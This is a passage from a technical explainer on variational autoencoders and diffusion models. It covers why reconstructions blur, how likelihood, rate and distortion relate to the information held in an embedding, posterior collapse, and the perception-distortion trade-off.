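Every guess along the way was an average of the originals compatible with the noisy picture. As the picture becomes less noisy, fewer originals are compatible with it, so each average covers fewer images, until it covers only one, which depends on the random starting noise. Lai and colleagues point out that samplers with only a few steps do return blurry images, for the same reason that the grey guess above was blurry. An ordinary VAE decoder makes its picture in one step, so no later steps can fill in details that the code doesn't specify.

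Many diffusion models with attractive samples, however, do not weight the denoising errors as the likelihood bound requires. Esfandiari and colleagues compared two models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, measuring likelihood in bits per dimension and image quality by gFID (lower is better for both). VDM, which uses the likelihood weighting, reached 2.64 bits per dimension and a gFID of 9.37. EDM, which is tuned for image quality, reached 3.21 and 2.02. Using EDM for the noisy early steps and VDM for the last, nearly clean ones avoided this trade-off, reaching 2.63 and 2.01.

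This happens because the two measures depend on different parts of the process. Likelihood is very sensitive to the exact pixel values set in the last steps, while the visible structure forms earlier. The two models also often produced very similar images from the same starting noise, despite their different objectives. Training for likelihood had optimized the network for details that barely affect how a picture looks, which is a different fault from averaging pictures together.

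Guidance is a further departure from likelihood. It exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without a label or caption. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, say that without guidance, samples from diffusion and autoregressive models are often less clear than the training images, which they attribute to the networks' finite capacity. Guidance makes samples more realistic but less varied, as *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (2026) also reports. This trade-off is roughly what the older explanation predicts for limited models. But Zheng and colleagues started from a gFID of 1.96 without guidance, so large likelihood-based models can do well without it.

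### A good likelihood with 99% noise

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show how little the likelihood reveals about samples. Take a good model $p$ and a useless one $q$ that produces white noise. Build a mixture that draws from $p$ 1% of the time and from $q$ otherwise. Its log-likelihood for any image satisfies

$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\geq\; \log p(x) - \log 100$$

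The mixture loses at most $\log 100$ in log-likelihood, about 4.6 nats or 6.6 bits per image, although 99 in 100 of its samples are noise. This limit does not grow with the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the score of a model like VDM would worsen by at most about 0.002 bits per dimension, less than the rounding in the published figure.

A model can also produce excellent samples but have a poor likelihood. For example, a model that stores the training images and returns one of them with imperceptible noise assigns extremely low density to new images. Mixing 1% of a good model with 99% of this lookup table gives both a good likelihood and convincing samples.

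The calculation confirms that maximum likelihood penalises unrealistic samples only weakly. It doesn't show that training produces them, since removing the noise from the mixture would still raise the likelihood. It also shows nothing specific to blur.

The mixture example does show that a model's samples can be a poor guide to how it handles real images. Theis and colleagues consider tasks such as filling in missing pixels, where the model starts from a real picture. If $p$ makes that picture 1,000 nats more probable than $q$ does, the picture almost certainly belongs to the $p$ component, so the mixture fills in the gap as well as $p$ alone would.

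Comparing likelihoods across model families also requires care. For VAEs and diffusion models, researchers usually report a lower bound on the likelihood, and *Generative Frontiers* (2026) warns that the gap between this bound and the true value depends on the model's structure. A model may therefore score worse only because its bound is looser.

### The suspects inside the VAE

The direction of the divergence does cause blur at one step. For a fixed code, the reconstruction term uses maximum likelihood to fit the decoder's distribution to the images compatible with that code. If that distribution is a single Gaussian, the fit centers it on the mean of those images, as in the example of one Gaussian and two clusters. With the reverse divergence, and clusters far enough apart, it would be centered on one of the images. The older explanation is therefore right about this step, but only when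 the code is ambiguous and the decoder's distribution has a single peak.

Reconstructions and samples both pass through the decoder, so the decoder distribution affects both. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the data distribution if the codes come from the encoder and the decoder can represent the distribution of images compatible with each code. PixelVAE, another model in Shirvani's history, supports this in practice. It keeps the VAE's lower bound but uses an autoregressive decoder. Its images are sharper, although such a decoder may ignore the code.

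Showing the mean of a Gaussian adds to the blur, because the mean is the Gaussian's most probable point, not a typical sample. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched diffusion models for images with unusually high likelihood and found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, which ordinary sampling does not produce. So a blurred image can have a very high density even under a model whose samples are sharp.

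A code that is too small or too noisy also harms both reconstructions and samples, because a decoder that has learned to return averages does so for codes drawn from the prior too. But such a code causes blur only when the decoder is simple.

Whether the encoder's restricted distribution causes blur is less clear. The true distribution of codes for an image may be curved or have several peaks, which the encoder's Gaussian cannot match. Training may then favour a decoder that suits the encoder over one that suits the data. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* therefore recommends a more flexible encoder, a more flexible generative model, or both. But *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Losses for Generative Modeling* (2017), citing earlier work, states that a VAE's output would remain blurry even if the encoder matched the true distribution exactly.

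A one-pixel example shows how reconstructions can be blurry even when the encoder is exact. Let the pixel's values follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let the decoder return $wz$ plus noise of variance 1, where $z$ is the code. The model's total variance is $w^2+1$, which exceeds the data's variance of 0.25 even at $w=0$, so maximum likelihood sets $w$ to 0. The true distribution of the code given the pixel is then the prior, which a Gaussian encoder can match exactly, and the bound equals the likelihood. Yet every reconstruction is the same average value, because of the fixed decoder variance rather than the encoder. A restricted encoder can make reconstructions and samples worse, but removing the restriction does not guarantee sharp images.

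Only the hole problem, the mismatch between the encoder's codes and the prior, leaves reconstructions unaffected. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this by training VAEs with autoregressive decoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without any divergence penalty, so nothing held the codes near the prior. Decoding codes drawn from the prior gave nonsense. They then generated images by encoding a picture, decoding the resulting code, encoding the new picture, and repeating the process. With this method, the same networks produced samples about as good as those of a regular VAE.

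## What does the reconstruction loss measure?

The reconstruction term of the ELBO depends on the code, the image the decoder produces from it, and the variance of the decoder's distribution around that image. Only the code is part of the embedding, so the same embedding can have very different reconstruction losses with different decoders, and an equal loss does not imply that two embeddings are similar.

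### The decoder variance

Written out in full, the distortion of one image under a Gaussian decoder is

$$-\log p(x|z) = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{2\sigma_x^2} + n\log\sigma_x + \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

When the variance is fixed, the last two terms are constants and training depends only on the product $\beta\sigma_x^2$. The likelihoods that researchers report for equivalent models can still differ greatly. For example, the CelebA-HQ tutorial's mean squared error of 0.026 over 12,288 pixel values gives a distortion of about 11,450 nats with a variance of 1 and about −4,990 nats with a variance of 0.026, although the code and the picture are identical. (The distortion can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) Kim and Lee found that VAE studies with similar-looking images often give log-likelihoods anywhere between $-10^6$ and $10^6$.

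Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, remove this arbitrariness by fitting the variance. Setting the derivative of the distortion with respect to $\sigma_x$ to zero gives

$$\sigma_x^2 = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

so the best shared variance is simply the mean squared error per pixel value, averaged over images and their random codes. Putting it back into the distortion gives

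$$D = \frac{n}{2}\log(\text{MSE}) + \frac{n}{2}(1+\log 2\pi)$$

The loss now depends on the logarithm of the error, as PSNR does. Halving the error lowers the distortion by $\frac{n}{2}\log 2$, or about 4,260 nats for the portraits, however large the error was to begin with.

This loss has no lower bound. In *On the Value of Infinite Gradients in Variational Autoencoder Models*, Dai, Wenliang and Wipf consider images that lie on an $r$-dimensional surface in the space of all pictures. Near perfect reconstruction, the loss of a sufficiently flexible VAE behaves like $(n-r)\log\sigma_x$. The decoder's density contributes the $n$, and the $r$ coordinates that must become ever more precise contribute the $-r$. As long as $n$ is larger than $r$, smaller errors always lower the loss. Weighting the second contribution by β changes the expression to $(n-\beta r)\log\sigma_x$. Once β exceeds $n/r$,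 the sign flips and the model lowers its loss by giving up accurate reconstruction. With $n=12{,}288$ pixel values and $r=64$ dimensions, this threshold is 192.

Rybkin and colleagues compared learned and hand-set variances on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. With the variance fixed at 1 and β set to values from 0.001 to 10, the best gFID was 27.93, at a β of 0.01. Learning a shared variance improved this to 22.25 in a single run, with a learned value equivalent to a β of 0.006. Lowering β increased the estimated information in the codes, but past a certain point the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior also grew rapidly. The learned variance settled near that point.

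They concluded that a β of 1 gives the best samples once the variance is learned. Kim and Lee disagree. Their Beta-Sigma VAE fits the variance to the error and keeps β as a separate weight. The variance can't absorb β in this model because $n\log\sigma_x$ is no longer a constant. On CelebA, the likelihood bound was best at a β of 1, but the gFID was best at a β of 10 (73.7, against 90.8 at a β of 1). No model with a fixed variance had a gFID below 126.4. The variance therefore describes the size of the errors, while β controls how closely the codes follow the prior.

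A better distortion does not always mean a better picture. When Rybkin and colleagues let the decoder output a separate variance for every pixel, the bound on the negative log-likelihood for SVHN improved from −3,349 to −3,592, but the gFID worsened from 22.25 to 114.7. They suspect that the model concentrates on pixels that are easy to predict. If a corner of the image is always black, reducing both the error and the standard deviation there from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 2.3 nats per pixel value, although no viewer would see the difference.

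### What a linear autoencoder keeps

The decoder variance also determines which features of the data enter the code. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies a VAE with a linear encoder and a linear decoder. Its best solution matches that of probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical method that describes data by the directions in which they vary most. Each direction can be worked out separately.

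Suppose the data have variance $\lambda$ along some direction. The decoder returns $wz$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_x^2$, so the model's variance along that direction is $w^2+\sigma_x^2$. Maximum likelihood makes this equal to $\lambda$ if it can, which gives $w^2 = \lambda-\sigma_x^2$. By Bayes' rule, the encoder then has mean $wx/\lambda$ and variance $\sigma_x^2/\lambda$. Decoding the mean gives

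$$\hat{x} = \frac{\lambda-\sigma_x^2}{\lambda}\,x$$

and the direction adds $\tfrac12\log(\lambda/\sigma_x^2)$ to the rate. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\sigma_x^2$, the best choice is $w=0$, as in the earlier one-pixel example.

With a decoder variance of 1 and data variances of 10, 2 and 0.5, the results are:

| Data variance | $w^2$ | Encoder variance | Size of reconstruction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
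| 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.15 nats |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.35 nats |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 nats |

Along this direction, the reconstruction is only 50% of $x$ because the decoder receives noisy codes during training and shrinks its output to limit the error from the noise. The encoder's mean is still an exact multiple of $x$, so doubling the reconstruction decoded from the mean recovers the original value. The rate limits the information in the noisy code, but researchers usually keep the noise-free mean as the embedding. Along the direction with variance 0.5, neither the noisy code nor the mean contains any information about $x$.

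Raising the decoder variance to 3 would also remove the direction with variance 2 from the code, and raising it above 10 would remove every direction. In both cases, some or all of the code carries no information about the input, which is called posterior collapse. Lowering the decoder variance has the opposite effect. If the code has two coordinates and the model learns the decoder variance, maximum likelihood sets it to 0.5, the variance of the direction left out. The reconstructions along the two encoded directions then grow to 95% and 75% of full size, and the total rate rises from 1.50 to 2.19 nats.

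Weighting the loss can change which directions the model keeps. If errors along the direction with variance 0.5 count four times as much, the effect is the same as doubling the scale of the data along that direction, which raises the variance to 2. The model then keeps the direction and uses 0.35 nats to encode it.

In the linear model, collapse comes from the decoder variance, not from the divergence term or an overly powerful decoder, which researchers often blame. The linear model's decoder is very weak, and Lucas and colleagues prove that the model's ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the exact likelihood.

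They then trained deep VAEs with 200 coordinates on MNIST, counting a coordinate as collapsed if its divergence stayed below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. About 90% of coordinates collapsed with a fixed variance of 10, 27% with 1, and 3% with 0.1. (These variances apply to transformed pixel values, not to a scale from 0 to 1.) Refitting the variance after training with it fixed at 10 improved the ELBO from −1,450 to −1,098, but the best model, which learned its variance from the start, reached −1,011. Refitting could not close this gap because the networks trained at 10 had never learned the missing features.

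Deep networks didn't follow the linear theory in every respect. On CelebA, 81% of coordinates collapsed when the variance was fixed at 10, 3% when it was fixed at 1, and 33% when it was fixed at 0.1. On MNIST, models that learned their variance ended at similar values, between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed coordinates ranged from 23% to 74%, depending on the variance's starting value.

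Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the threshold to non-linear networks in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They predict complete collapse when the decoder variance exceeds the largest variance of the data along any direction. They tested this on synthetic data whose largest variance was 1, using a VAE with two hidden layers in the encoder and two in the decoder. The rate fell to zero at a decoder variance of 1, as predicted. For their preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, the threshold is 23.78. The derivation checks only whether small departures from the collapsed solution improve the loss, so it does not rule out a better solution further away.

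### Bounds on the information in a code

Information theory relates the distortion to the code without reference to any particular kind of decoder. Let $H$ be the entropy of the data, the average number of nats needed to specify an image exactly. Let $H(X|Z)$ be the number still needed when the code is known. The mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;Z) = H - H(X|Z)$$

A perfect decoder would give every image its true probability given the code, $q(x|z)$, and its distortion would be $H(X|Z)$. For any other decoder,

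$$D = H(X|Z) + \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\text{KL}(q(x|z)\,\|\,p(x|z))\big]$$

The divergence here is the decoder's own shortfall and cannot be negative. The rate has a similar surplus, since it equals the mutual information plus the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, combine the two facts:

$$H - D \;\leq\; I(X;Z) \;\leq\; R$$

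In the linear example with a decoder variance of 1 and Gaussian data, $H-D$ is 1.40 nats, while $R$ and the true mutual information are both 1.50 nats. The gap of 0.10 nats comes entirely from the direction with variance 0.5, where the decoder's distribution is too wide.

The same bounds hold for text. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses this relation to show that when a code contains little information about a passage, even the best possible decoder has a higher reconstruction loss. How much each nat helps depends on the data. A few nats about topic and style may help a lot if they largely determine the wording, but not if almost every word must be specified separately.

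Adding the expressions for distortion and rate gives

$$D + R = H + \text{decoder shortfall} + \text{prior mismatch}$$

The ELBO is $-(D+R)$, and the mutual information cancels in this sum. The ELBO therefore depends on how well the decoder and the prior fit, but not directly on how much information passes between the encoder and decoder.

Suppose the entropy of the data is 80 nats. A model with $D=80$ and $R=0$ has an ELBO of −80, and so does a model with $D=60$ and $R=20$. The bounds fix the mutual information at exactly 0 nats for the first model and exactly 20 for the second. Because the ELBOs are equal, neither training by the ELBO nor comparing ELBOs afterwards favors the model whose code contains information about the data.

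### Equal scores, different codes

Alemi and colleagues first showed this on artificial data. They generated a noisy number from a hidden choice between two options, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and sorted it into one of 30 bins. The number contained 0.5 nats of information about the choice. A flexible VAE trained by the ELBO reproduced the distribution of the numbers, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats. It matched the distribution equally well, and its codes formed two clusters corresponding to the hidden options. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results. However, the second method was given the correct rate, which a practitioner would have to guess.

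For a test on images they trained 12 VAE architectures on black-and-white MNIST digits, in 209 runs. The best negative ELBO was 80.2 nats, from a model with a rate of zero. Four runs of a single architecture, which had an autoregressive decoder and a flexible prior, differed only in β:

| β | Rate $R$ | Distortion $D$ | $D+R$ | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Realistic digits unrelated to the input |
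| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Usually the right digit, in a varying style |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128.4 | The right digit in the right style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 160.8 | Nearly exact copies |

With β at 1.1, the model reconstructed an 8 as a 3. With β at 1.0, it reconstructed a 2 as a 2 but added a loop at the bottom. The first model's code is empty, while the second's generally identifies the digit, yet their total losses differ by only 0.3 nats. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, gave a similar result: 14 models had negative ELBOs below 91.2 nats, with rates from 0.0074 to 10.92.

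A high rate can also overstate how much information a code holds about the image. The best negative ELBO is an upper bound on the entropy, so a binary MNIST digit contains at most about 80.2 nats of information. The code with a rate of 156 nats can't hold more than that about the digit, so at least about 76 nats of its rate must come from a mismatch between its codes and the prior. This is consistent with the model's very poor samples.

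### Why a powerful decoder can ignore the code

The two-pixel images from earlier, in which $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally common, show how the decoder affects the value of a code. If the decoder treats the pixels as independent and the code is empty, the distortion is 1.39 nats. A code that identified the image would reduce the distortion to zero at a rate of 0.69 nats, which lowers the sum of rate and distortion by 0.69 nats.

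An autoregressive decoder can make the second pixel the opposite of the first, so its distortion is only 0.69 with an empty code. A code that identifies the image would again bring the distortion to zero, but its rate would be at least 0.69, so the total of rate and distortion would be no lower. With Gaussian codes the total is slightly higher, because the codes for the two images cannot be fully separate and still add up to a Gaussian prior. The empty code therefore gives the better ELBO.

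Zhao and colleagues make the general argument by writing the negative ELBO, up to a constant, as the sum of two divergences. The first is the divergence of the model from the data, and the second is the average divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the image. If the decoder can model the data without the code, both can be zero even when the code is independent of the image, so an informative code cannot lower the loss further. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) gives the same explanation, that with such a decoder, training does little to reward an informative encoder, so the ELBO's divergence term dominates.

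Zhao and colleagues tested this with a PixelCNN, an autoregressive image network, as the decoder. On MNIST, training by the ELBO drove the estimated mutual information to zero, while the samples remained good. When they removed the divergence term, the information stayed high. This is what the theory predicts, because for a perfect decoder the reconstruction term alone equals

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)] = I(X;Z) - H$$

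Since $H$ is constant, maximising this quantity maximises the information in the code. The divergence term cancels that benefit.

Their method of estimating mutual information from $M$ examples cannot return more than $\log M$, so the high estimates are a poor guide to the true values, but this limit does not affect the fall to zero. On CIFAR-10, the decoder still used the codes even with the ELBO, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to their PixelCNN being too weak to model colour photographs by itself. A decoder powerful enough to make the embedding uninformative on easy data can therefore leave it informative on harder data.

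Several remedies make the code informative by changing the objective. Alemi and colleagues lowered β below 1 or trained towards a target rate. Another common method starts with a small weight on the divergence and gradually raises it to 1, but Lucas and colleagues found that the code typically collapses again once ordinary training resumes. Braithwaite and Kleijn (2018), in *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders*, instead fix the encoder's noise in advance. If each of $d$ coordinates has a total variance of 1, of which $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is noise, the code can carry at most

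$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\ \text{bits}$$

With 64 coordinates and a noise variance of 0.25, the limit is 64 bits. The designer chooses this capacity, and training determines what information fills it.

### Losses that are not likelihoods

Modern image autoencoders often add a perceptual loss, such as LPIPS, or an adversarial loss from a GAN-style discriminator to the pixel loss. The sum is generally not a negative log-likelihood, so $H-D$ is no longer a lower bound on the information. The rate is still an upper bound, because it depends only on the encoder and the prior.

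Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, measured how such terms affect the rate. They mixed squared error with an adversarial loss, LPIPS or a loss on features from the vision model DINOv2, and rescaled the mixture so that only its composition changed. In every configuration they tested, on CelebA and on small ImageNet images, increasing the added term's share lowered the rate at the same β.

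The theoretical argument relies on the feature networks magnifying the difference between two pictures by at most a limited factor. Pictures with nearly equal pixels must therefore have nearly equal features, though pictures with nearly equal features can still differ in many pixels. After rescaling, an ideal code thus needs no more information to meet a target on the feature loss than to meet the same target on the pixel loss. The proof covers only ideal codes, which is why the experiments matter.

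The loss also affected how the encoder divided its precision. When Strano and colleagues held the rate constant, squared error concentrated precision in a few coordinates, whereas the added terms spread it more evenly. Two codes with the same rate can therefore be organised differently, and they warn that reconstructions alone may not reveal either change.

*Unified Latents (UL)* (2026) describes the practical consequence for latent diffusion models, which generate images in the code space of an autoencoder. Because the decoder has no likelihood-based loss, developers must set the weight of the divergence by hand, and it is hard to reason about how much information the codes contain. UL ties the encoder's noise to the lowest noise level of a diffusion prior, which gives a tight upper bound on the number of bits in the codes.

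### What low and high distortion can prove

For a likelihood loss, the inequality $I(X;Z) \geq H - D$ gives only a lower bound on the information in the code. If the distortion $D$ is well below the entropy $H$, the code must carry information, however powerful the decoder is. But a high distortion does not show that information is missing. If we replace a good autoencoder's decoder with one that returns the same grey picture for every code, the distortion rises sharply but the embeddings stay the same.

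Less extreme cases are just as ambiguous. If the data has an entropy of 80 nats and the model has a distortion of 80 and a rate of 20, the code may hold anywhere from 0 to 20 nats of information about the data. It could hold almost none, or it could hold close to 20 nats, all of which a weak decoder needs to reach the same distortion that an autoregressive decoder reaches without any code.

Using the guarantee requires a value for $H$, which is unknown for natural images. A model's negative ELBO gives an upper bound on $H$, but the guarantee requires a lower bound. If the entropy of the MNIST digits is close to 80 nats, the code with a distortion of 4.8 nats holds at least 75 nats of information. If the entropy is lower, the guaranteed amount is lower too. Squared error gives a cruder test that doesn't require the entropy. With an empty code, the best reconstruction is the average of all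 images, and its expected error is the total variance of the pixels. Any smaller expected error proves that the code contains some information about the image, but not how much. In the linear example, the total variance is 12.5 and the expected error with noisy codes is 2.5.

Even perfect reconstruction of the training images may require very little information in the code. A set of 50,000 different images, all equally likely, has an entropy of $\log 50{,}000$, or 10.8 nats. The code only has to identify the image, because the decoder can store the picture in its weights. Dai and colleagues note that a single coordinate would be enough for any finite training set if the decoder could be arbitrarily complex. Low distortion on new images is much stronger evidence that the code is informative, because the decoder cannot have memorised them, but it still doesn't distinguish information about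 wallpaper from information about faces.

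## Do sharper reconstructions mean that the embedding holds more?

Developers can sharpen an autoencoder's blurry reconstructions by enlarging its code, training it with a different loss, or giving it a decoder that picks one plausible image instead of averaging many. A larger code can hold more information about the input, but a new decoder cannot add information to an existing code, even if it produces sharper images. The effect of a new loss is harder to judge because training with it usually changes the encoder too.

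### Enlarging the code

The KL-VAE, the autoencoder behind many image generators, reconstructs images better when its code is larger, even if the decoder stays the same size. Its training combines absolute pixel error, LPIPS, an adversarial loss and the usual divergence penalty. *SSDD* (Vallaeys, Verbeek and Cord, 2025) lists results for several versions on ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. A version with a code of 1,024 numbers has an rFID of 2.93 and a PSNR of 20.57 decibels. With 4,096 numbers and a decoder of the same size, the rFID is 0.82 and the PSNR 23.88 decibels. The rise in PSNR means that the squared error roughly halved, so the larger code very probably holds more information about each photograph.

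Some recent models encode detail separately. *DA-VAE* (2026) divides the code into a base part and a detail part. With both parts, its reconstructions of ImageNet photographs reach an rFID of 0.47 and a PSNR of 28.53. Setting the detail part to zero worsens rFID to 2.93 and PSNR to 24.71, and the pictures lose fine features such as faces and lettering.

*DecQ* (2026) adds queries to an autoencoder whose encoder is a frozen vision network. The queries collect fine detail from the network's intermediate layers, which raises the PSNR from 19.13 to 22.76 and improves the rFID from 0.69 to 0.47. The vision network already contained this detail, but the original embedding, taken from the end of the network, had lost much of it.

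### Changing the loss

Bredell and colleagues penalise blur directly while keeping a Gaussian decoder. During training, a small second network takes the code and estimates how strongly the VAE has blurred the image. If the blur multiplies a frequency by $K$, the loss multiplies the error at that frequency by

$$w = \frac{K}{K^2 + C}$$

before squaring it (the formula is written here for a symmetric blur). With $C=0.025$, the squared error at an untouched frequency, where $K=1$, has a weight of 0.95. At a frequency reduced to a fifth of its strength, the weight is about 9.5. The constant $C$ keeps the weights from growing without limit, although it also means that a frequency the blur has erased completely gets no weight at all. In terms of likelihood, the weighting amounts to a Gaussian whose errors at neighbouring pixels are correlated.

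Compared with squared error, this loss raised the PSNR from 22.51 to 23.21 and improved LPIPS from 0.166 to 0.125 on CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels, with a code of 256 numbers. A perceptual loss based on VGG features achieved a better LPIPS of 0.093, but its PSNR was only 17.64. Bredell and colleagues note that perceptual losses often score well on perceptual metrics despite obvious artefacts. Their best model treats the normalising term of the Gaussian as constant, which weakens its connection to the likelihood. A version that let the term vary reached a PSNR of only 19.51. Some blur remained in the best model, which they attribute to the limited code.

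Xu and colleagues drop the likelihood altogether. For each image, their model draws several codes from the encoder's distribution and decodes them all. The loss is the energy score,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}-x\| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}-\hat{x}'\|$$

where $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{x}'$ are two of the decoded pictures. The first term favours pictures close to the original, and the second favours variety among them. For the two-pixel images, always returning grey scores 0.71, while returning the two sharp images at random scores 0.35, so averaging no longer gives the lower loss. (With squared distances, both would score 0.5.) Xu and colleagues report better reconstructions and samples than VAEs trained by likelihood.

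None of these results settles how much information the code holds. Bredell and colleagues retrained the encoder and retuned the weight of the divergence for each loss, so both how much information the code held and what that information was may have changed. In the experiments described in the previous section, Strano and colleagues found that adding perceptual or adversarial terms lowered the rate at the same β, so sharper reconstructions can come with a code that holds less information.

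Changing the loss can also change which information the embedding holds. For Gaussian data that vary along several independent directions, a code that minimises squared error leaves out the directions with the least variance. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, point out that when the outputs must also follow the statistics of the data, the best code uses some of its rate on every direction, including the low-variance ones that often correspond to fine detail.

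### Decoders that pick one image

According to Shirvani, in PixelVAE, a VAE with an autoregressive decoder, the code determines the overall content of the picture and the decoder produces the local detail.

Diffusion decoders have since taken over this role. *Flow to the Mode* (2025) introduced the first diffusion autoencoder to reach the state of the art in reconstructing ImageNet photographs. SSDD, by Vallaeys and colleagues, does without an adversarial loss. During training, its decoder receives a photograph mixed with noise, along with the photograph's code stretched to the same height and width, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the clean photograph. Additional losses compare the result with the original using LPIPS and align the decoder's internal features with those of DINOv2. The trained decoder starts from pure noise and produces a picture in eight steps. A copy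 of it then learns to produce the eight-step result in one step, so the final model needs only one. Different starting noise gives different pictures from the same code.

Vallaeys and colleagues trained decoders of several sizes on one frozen encoder, so every decoder received exactly the same embeddings. These are the results for codes of 1,024 numbers, with the KL-VAE for comparison:

| Decoder | Encoder | Parameters (millions) | rFID | PSNR |
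|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDD-S | Shared, frozen | 13.4 | 2.29 | 15.59 |
| SSDD-M | Shared, frozen | 48.0 | 1.23 | 17.13 |
| SSDD-XL | Shared, frozen | 153.8 | 0.89 | 17.72 |
| KL-VAE | Its own | 36.4 | 2.93 | 20.57 |

Replacing the smallest SSDD decoder with the largest cut the rFID by more than half without changing the embeddings. The PSNR also rose by 2.1 decibels, so the larger decoder made better use of the information in the embeddings. Yet the KL-VAE matched the original pixels best, despite having the worst rFID in the table.

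This conflict disappeared with codes of 4,096 numbers on a finer grid, which specify more of the picture and leave less for the decoder to fill in. SSDD-XL scored better than the KL-VAE on both rFID (0.35 against 0.87) and PSNR (24.60 against 24.11).

### The perception–distortion trade-off

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) explains why a more realistic reconstruction can be less accurate. The paper studies image restoration, in which an algorithm estimates an original image from a damaged version, such as a noisy or shrunken copy. A lossy code can take the place of the damaged version.

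Distortion, in their terms, is the average dissimilarity between each output and its original. Perceptual quality concerns only how closely the outputs, taken together, follow the distribution of real images. Suppose an ideal observer has to decide whether a picture is real or an output, and both are equally common. The observer is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,d_{\text{TV}}(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\hat{x}})$$

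where $d_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. When the distributions coincide, the observer can do no better than toss a coin. A decoder that ignored its code and returned random real photographs would pass this test perfectly, with terrible distortion.

If we limit how much distortion a decoder may produce, raising the limit admits more decoders and rules out none, so the best achievable realism improves or stays the same. This holds for every measure of distortion, including SSIM and distances between VGG features. A well-chosen measure might favour realistic outputs for one particular distribution of images, but Blau and Michaeli prove that if the measure has a single best output for each damaged image, arbitrarily small changes in the data can stop it from doing so. They found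 the conflict between low distortion and realism milder for measures that capture similarity of content.

They illustrated the trade-off with pictures made up of 100 handwritten digits and blanks, covered in heavy noise. They trained a network to remove the noise, using squared error plus an adversarial loss. As the weight of the adversarial loss rose from 0 to 0.3, the network's outputs went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. Returning the single most probable original also avoids averaging, but this method returned blanks more often as the noise increased. Each blank was sharp and valid, but there were far too many of them.

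Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs. None was both the most realistic and the most accurate. The most realistic had root-mean-square errors nearly $\sqrt2$ times those of the most accurate, or almost twice the squared error.

### Why sampling doubles the squared error

Drawing a sharp image $x'$ at random from $q(x|z)$, instead of returning the conditional mean $m$, doubles the squared error, as the two-pixel example showed. Expanding the square shows why:

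$$\mathbb{E}\|x-x'\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x-m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|x'-m\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-m)\cdot(x'-m)\big]$$

Given the code, $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the same distribution with mean $m$, so the last term is zero and the first two each equal $D_{\min}$, the error of the blurred mean. The total error is therefore exactly $2D_{\min}$, but the outputs over all codes have the same distribution as real images.

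Perfect realism never requires a larger error than random sampling gives, and *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that other perfectly realistic decoders often have a smaller one. For example, if a single Gaussian number has variance 1 and a Gaussian code leaves a variance of 0.25 undetermined, the conditional mean has an error of 0.25 but a variance of only 0.75. Multiplying the conditional mean by 1.155 restores the variance to 1 and raises the error to 0.27, compared with 0.50 for random sampling.

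The drawback of such a correction is that the stretched value no longer matches the code. A restored JPEG picture is consistent if compressing it again gives back the same file. *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (2022) relies on an earlier result that the only way to be both consistent and perfectly realistic is to draw at random from the compatible originals.

In some settings the full factor of two is unavoidable. Chen and Khisti describe one in which a long sequence of independent data points is compressed as well as possible for squared error. If the encoder and decoder share no random numbers and the whole reconstructed sequence must be realistic, the smallest possible error is exactly twice what it would be without the realism requirement. The best encoder for squared error still suffices, so only the decoder has to change.

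Mixing the blurred mean with the sample trades some accuracy for sharpness. A picture that lies a fraction $t$ of the way from the mean to the sample has an error of $(1+t^2)D_{\min}$, so the halfway picture has 25% more error than the mean.

### One embedding, many pictures

When the decoder's only inputs are the code and some random noise, its picture cannot contain more information about the original than the code does:

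$$I(x;\hat{x}) \leq I(x;z)$$

A better decoder adds general knowledge of images, stored in its weights during training. It can draw typical eyelashes, but if the embedding doesn't record where this person's eyelashes are, their positions are a guess.

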